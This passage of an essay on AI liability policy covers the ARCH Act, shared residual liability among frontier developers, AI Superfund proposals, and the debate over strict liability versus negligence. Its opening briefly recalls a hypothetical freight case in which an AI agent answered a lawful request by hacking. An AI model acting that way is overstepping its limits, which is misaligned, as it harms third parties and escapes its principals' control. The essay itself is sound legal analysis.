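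This objection is strongest when a user deliberately breaks the law with an ordinary tool. It does not fit the freight example, where the user made a lawful request and the agent responded by hacking. The developer had more control over that behaviour than the shipping company did. A strict rule might still discourage a developer from selling a useful agent if nobody yet knows how to make it fully predictable.

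### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The present Congress ends on January 3, and any bills it has not passed will lapse, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

The change probably helps Trahan most, because her party will control the House and she sits on its Energy and Commerce Committee. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship, though he has worked with Democrats on both of his liability bills. Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor. Any bill will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Sponsors can cite Bessent's argument for making creators liable, but the administration has so far preferred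 to rely on existing law.

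## Proposals for shared liability among AI developers

Lawyers and advocacy groups have also proposed rules for harm on a much larger scale, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Some of these rules could make one developer pay for a catastrophe that another developer's model caused. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act.

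### What the ARCH Act covers

The bill would make the largest AI developers strictly liable when a general-purpose model causes any of the following:

- 100 or more deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

The deaths or injuries may come from a single event or add up over 12 months across all of one developer's models. The bill could therefore cover ordinary accidents if there were enough of them. Suppose a developer's update makes the AI assistants at hundreds of clinics give the same wrong answer about warfarin. If at least 500 patients suffer serious bleeding within a year, the developer is strictly liable to all of them. With fewer injuries, patients can sue only under existing law.

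Only "frontier AI developers" would be liable. These are companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and that develop, maintain or control a general-purpose model capable of causing harm on this scale.

The bill would declare their work abnormally dangerous, a category of activities, such as storing explosives, for which courts already impose strict liability. Courts could do the same without a statute. But van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) say in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that judges are generally quite hesitant to add to the category, and usually do not apply it to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it.

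Liability would be joint and several among all the frontier developers in the "chain of development". The chain includes the developer of the base model, any frontier developer that materially fine-tuned it, and any that released the weights behind the harmful use. A developer that pays could seek contribution from the others. The court would divide the loss according to how much each firm's work on the model's capabilities contributed to the harm, how much the firm shaped how the model was set up, and how close its actions were to the harm. These factors do not include how careful each firm was, so a developer that tested its model thoroughly could owe as large a share as one that did not.

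Independent deployers, cloud providers, users and universities would owe nothing under the Act, although other laws would still apply to them. The Act would also void any contract that requires them to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under it. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that developers use such contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model. Frontier developers could still indemnify each other.

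LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, favours giving firms wide freedom to divide liability by contract. It makes an exception for harm to third parties, who have no contract with any of the firms. This exception would cover most victims of a catastrophe.

### A catastrophe from another firm's open weights

Suppose a frontier developer publishes a model's weights. A second firm downloads them, fine-tunes the model to be better at finding security flaws, and releases the result. Criminals use the modified model to shut down a hospital network, causing $2 billion of damage. A court attributes 40% of the harm to the first developer and 60% to the second firm. The first developer can pay the full amount.

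| Second firm | First developer's final loss under the Act | Second firm's final loss under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer with ample assets | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Frontier developer with $200 million | $1.8 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Start-up that has never trained a frontier model | $2 billion | $0 |

The last row follows from the definition of a frontier developer, which depends on the size of a firm's training runs and not on what it did to this model. A start-up that deliberately removed the safeguards would owe nothing under the Act. The victims could sue it for negligence, and the first developer could try to recover money from it under ordinary contribution law, but a start-up would probably have little money.

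The first developer's best defence would be that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the attack, or that its own part was too remote. Neither defence is strong if the developer knew that people routinely retrain open models and remove their safeguards. The institute's approach is a sensible way to make a developer think hard before publishing weights it can never recall, but it is much harder to defend as a way to divide blame between these two firms.

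The bill makes a developer that publishes weights liable for foreseeable catastrophes within five years of publication. But the general rule on the chain of development, which includes the developer of the base model, has no time limit. If the attack came in the sixth year, the first developer would argue that the five-year rule replaces the general rule, and the victims would argue that the general rule still applies. The institute's own summary mentions only the five years, which supports the developer's reading.

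Joint liability adds nothing when only one company trained and released the model, because no other firm is liable. If that company cannot pay, the victims bear the remaining losses. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a different solution, modelled on the rules for nuclear power. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap well above what it could be expected to pay, and would have to carry insurance. The ARCH Act has no cap and does not require insurance.

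### Making rivals cover an insolvent developer

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a frontier AI developer is insolvent, the other frontier developers pay the damages it cannot. He bases the proposal on guaranty associations, through which insurers in a US state cover the claims of an insurer that has failed. A formula would set each developer's share according to its risk, which might be measured by its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

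Suppose Developer A has $20 billion in assets and a 2% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. If the harm happens, A loses all its assets and three rivals cover the other $30 billion. Under the formula, B pays $15 billion, C pays $9 billion and D pays $6 billion.

A could halve the risk with a $400 million safety program, which would avoid $500 million of expected harm. But A would save only $200 million, since it cannot lose more than its assets. Under ordinary liability, A does not buy the program, and its rivals have no financial reason to contribute. Under Friedman's rule, the program would save B $150 million, C $90 million and D $60 million, for a total of $300 million. They could pay A the remaining $200 million of the program's cost and still save $100 million.

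Friedman expects shared liability to lead rival developers to monitor one another. They might agree on safety practices, hire outside auditors or share tools for controlling dangerous models. They might also form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many of the largest American law firms have done. A mutual could give more cover to members that met higher safety standards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) supports both residual liability and an industry mutual. It argues that developers already share a reputational risk, because an AI disaster comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage all their reputations.

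The arrangement does little to weaken A's incentives if rivals pay only after A has lost everything, because A would lose $20 billion under either rule. The remaining loss falls on rivals instead of victims, and rivals are better placed to reduce the risk beforehand. But Friedman worries that bankrupting A could destroy useful safety work or send its staff and technology to a less careful company, so he considers letting rivals pay earlier, perhaps as a loan that A must repay.

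The formula is a weaker part of the proposal because Friedman wants safer firms to pay less, but computing power and revenue mostly measure size. A large, careful developer could pay more than a small, reckless one, and could lower its bill by shrinking but not by testing more. A better formula would need a reliable measure of safety, which is hard to produce.

The industry can also pay only so much. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Liability of that size would probably bankrupt the rivals too, which is the domino effect that Kornhauser and Revesz described.

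### Free-riding and collusion

Each rival would prefer the others to pay for A's safety program. If C refuses to contribute, B and D still save $210 million between them, enough to cover the $200 million A needs, so C benefits without paying. D could do the same. If both refuse, B would have to pay $200 million to save $150 million, so A never gets the program. The problem gets worse with more firms, because each saves less.

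Safety research creates a similar temptation to free-ride, since rivals can copy a new tool once its inventor has released it. Friedman argues that shared liability gives every developer a reason to create such tools and give them away. It does strengthen that reason, but each firm would still count only its own share of the savings. A mutual insurer could reduce free-riding by collecting premiums from every member, if the law made membership compulsory or staying out expensive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) suggests an insurance mandate focused on catastrophic risks and designed to encourage a specialised insurer or mutual.

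Cooperation between competitors also carries a risk of collusion. Developers that meet to discuss safety could agree to delay new models, keep prices high or set audit rules that a new competitor cannot afford. They would also learn about each other's unreleased products. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes the opposite danger, that developers who want to work together to prevent a catastrophe hold back for fear of breaking competition law.

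Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal already, but suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to remove doubt. An exemption limited to outside audits and shared research would give companies few chances to hurt customers. Extending it to agreements on release dates would give them many more, but delaying a dangerous model may be the most useful thing they could agree to do. A regulator could approve each delay, though Friedman's proposal is partly meant to avoid relying on slow regulators.

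### An AI Superfund modelled on climate law

Friedman's rule would apply after one identifiable company caused a disaster. But often nobody can say which company's model contributed to a particular loss. Frazier (2024), in *Building an AI Superfund*, proposes charging developers for costs that AI imposes on the public as a whole. He takes the idea from Vermont's Climate Superfund Act. Under that act, companies responsible for roughly a billion tons or more of greenhouse gases over about two decades must pay for a share of the state's climate damage, in proportion to those emissions. The state plans to spend the money on preparing for and repairing damage such as that from the July 2023 floods.

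In Frazier's example, cyberattacks increase and researchers trace part of the increase to better AI models. The developers of those models would then repay part of what the state spent on recovery. He would also charge large companies that adopt AI so quickly that they cause widespread unemployment. He acknowledges that the scheme depends on assigning each company's share fairly and accurately, but thinks this may be easier than it looks because a handful of companies dominate the market.

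When only a few companies develop AI models, it is easier to decide whom to charge, but not how much. A ton of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, but one chatbot may help criminals far more than another. Suppose a state spends $100 million on recovery, and one developer has half of all users but made only a tenth of the models. It would owe $50 million if charged by its share of users, or $10 million if charged by its share of models. A charge based on users would also give developers too little reward for care. If that developer's safeguards prevented $10 million of public costs, its own bill would fall by only $5 million.

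Frazier expected companies to challenge the climate laws in court, and the federal government has challenged them too. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2024, and in May 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice sued both states, arguing among other things that federal air-pollution law overrides theirs. That argument would not apply to AI, because Congress has passed no comparable statute for it.

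An AI law that covered past releases would also face the objection that the state is charging companies for conduct that was legal at the time. Federal courts have rejected due process objections to the original Superfund's retroactive liability, but they relied on each company's direct connection to a contaminated site. A developer's connection to a statewide rise in cyberattacks is much looser.

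Weil (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Liability* that Frazier later came to support a federal moratorium on state AI regulation, partly because he thought a patchwork of liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

### Hilbert's use of Superfund

Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (PNAS, October 2026) uses the original Superfund as a model for dividing liability. In his example, one company supplies training data, another trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. Hilbert would set each company's share by how far its intentions shaped the harmful output, and would assign more responsibility to companies with more specific intentions.

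He describes Superfund as a system in which each party "is liable for its share and bears the burden of demonstrating otherwise". But Superfund usually makes each party liable for the whole cleanup unless that party proves that the harm is divisible.

If the fine-tuner were bankrupt, the victim would bear its share of the loss under the rule as Hilbert describes it, while the solvent companies would usually bear it under Superfund's actual rule. Elsewhere in the paper, Hilbert accepts joint and several liability for cases where several firms' choices produced harm that nobody can cleanly separate. Many AI accidents, including the clinic case, would fit that description, so his exception could apply to many of the cases his rule is meant to cover.

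If each company's share depended on how specific its intentions were, liability would also tend to shift toward the companies that deploy the models. A developer makes general choices about a model's behaviour, while a clinic decides which questions its assistant will answer. If each company owed only its own share, victims would often depend on the smaller firms for compensation.

Two of Hilbert's other models avoid the problem by pooling money. US vaccine makers pay a tax on every dose into a compensation fund, and nuclear operators contribute to a common insurance pool. Hilbert notes that about 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not conclude that a vaccine caused the injury. An AI fund could pay a patient quickly without deciding which company was at fault, but a flat charge per query would be the same for careless and careful developers.

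### The case for strict liability

Rules for sharing liability have little effect if courts rarely hold a developer liable, as Friedman says of his own proposal. The choice between strict liability and negligence is therefore important for all the proposals.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, they might ask whether an AI developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understood. Weil thinks best practices may not be good enough, because making advanced AI safe is an unsolved technical problem. If developers had to pay for harm however careful they were, they would have to consider whether to release a model at all.

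Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He points out that courts can treat releasing something dangerous as careless in itself. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also suggests that a jury should be able to infer carelessness without further evidence when a model has plainly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user's suicide.

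Those changes would close much of the gap that worries Weil. But the drug case is an imperfect guide. A general-purpose model may be useful to millions of people even if it is dangerous to a few, so a jury would find it harder to conclude that nobody should have released it.

Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability doesn't account for benefits to people who don't pay the developer. Suppose releasing a security tool would earn its developer $10 million, save the public $100 million and cause $30 million of expected harm. A careful developer could release it under negligence but would expect to lose $20 million under strict liability. Weil argues that customers would pay higher prices for AI whose benefits exceed its risks, but those prices would reflect only the benefits to customers, not the benefits to everyone else. Weil also accepts that liability does not solve the related problem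 of companies doing too little safety research.

### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better when an accident would bankrupt the developer, for the reason Shavell gave in his model of judgment-proof firms. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety program. The table adds each program's cost to the developer's expected liability, assuming that courts make no mistakes.

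| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost under strict liability | Total cost under negligence, if the advanced program is enough | Total cost under negligence, if only the comprehensive program is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
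| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced one if courts accept that as reasonable care. But if courts demand the comprehensive program, the developer chooses the basic one again, because complying would cost it more than risking bankruptcy. No rule that works only by threatening the developer's assets could make it spend $200 million, even though moving from the basic program to the comprehensive one would avoid $1.8 billion of expected harm. Ramakrishnan's numbers therefore support his claim that negligence can do better than strict liability, but only within a narrow range.

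Weil proposes making developers pay for near misses. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk. This could work if near misses are common, but Weil concedes that it would fail if there were only a few. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for a disaster 1,000 times larger than a company could insure. If a company could insure $20 billion of harm, covering a $16 trillion disaster would take 800 near misses per disaster.

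### Why liability may discourage disclosure

Ramakrishnan's most serious objection is that liability gives developers a reason not to study their models' dangers. This applies to every form of liability, including the negligence rule he prefers. A developer that studies these dangers creates evidence that a victim's lawyer can use to show that the model caused the harm and that the company knew about the risk. Proof that it knew can also lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have had the same reason to avoid studying their products. Ramakrishnan finds the problem especially troubling for AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies, and society relies on them to discover the risks.

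Defenders of strict liability can reply that it makes ignorance less useful to developers. The victim doesn't have to prove what the developer knew, and a developer that expects to pay $50 million for a fault has good reason to spend $1 million finding it first. Ramakrishnan thinks this only partly solves the problem, because juries would still award more against a company that had known about the danger. He adds that strict liability makes evidence about the cause of the harm even more damaging to the developer. For example, a developer's API logs may show that criminals used its model, whereas an open-weight release leaves no such record. Under negligence, a court can at least hold the riskier form of release against the developer.

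Which side is right probably depends on whether victims can trace the harm without the developer's help. The patient in the clinic case has a transcript of the assistant's answer, so the developer gains little by not testing for drug interactions. A hospital hit by a cyberattack may never learn that the attackers used AI, so a developer that investigates could create the only evidence against itself.

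Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that openness can benefit responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of good management can significantly reduce a company's liability. But such records help most when a company has managed its risks well, so a developer has less reason to record a danger it has not fixed.

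The objection also weakens Weil's proposal on near misses, because a developer that quietly fixes a near miss avoids the punitive damages. The rivals in Friedman's proposal would face a similar obstacle, since they cannot monitor risks that a developer never investigates.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for and disclose harm they have caused, and could make executives personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had not hired independent investigators. But he doubts these measures would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to check developers' work before anything goes wrong. In 2024, he argued that it might be too early for detailed regulation, but he changed his mind as models became more dangerous. Weil still prefers liability, though he accepts that governments may need to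 approve models before release if near misses turn out to be rare.
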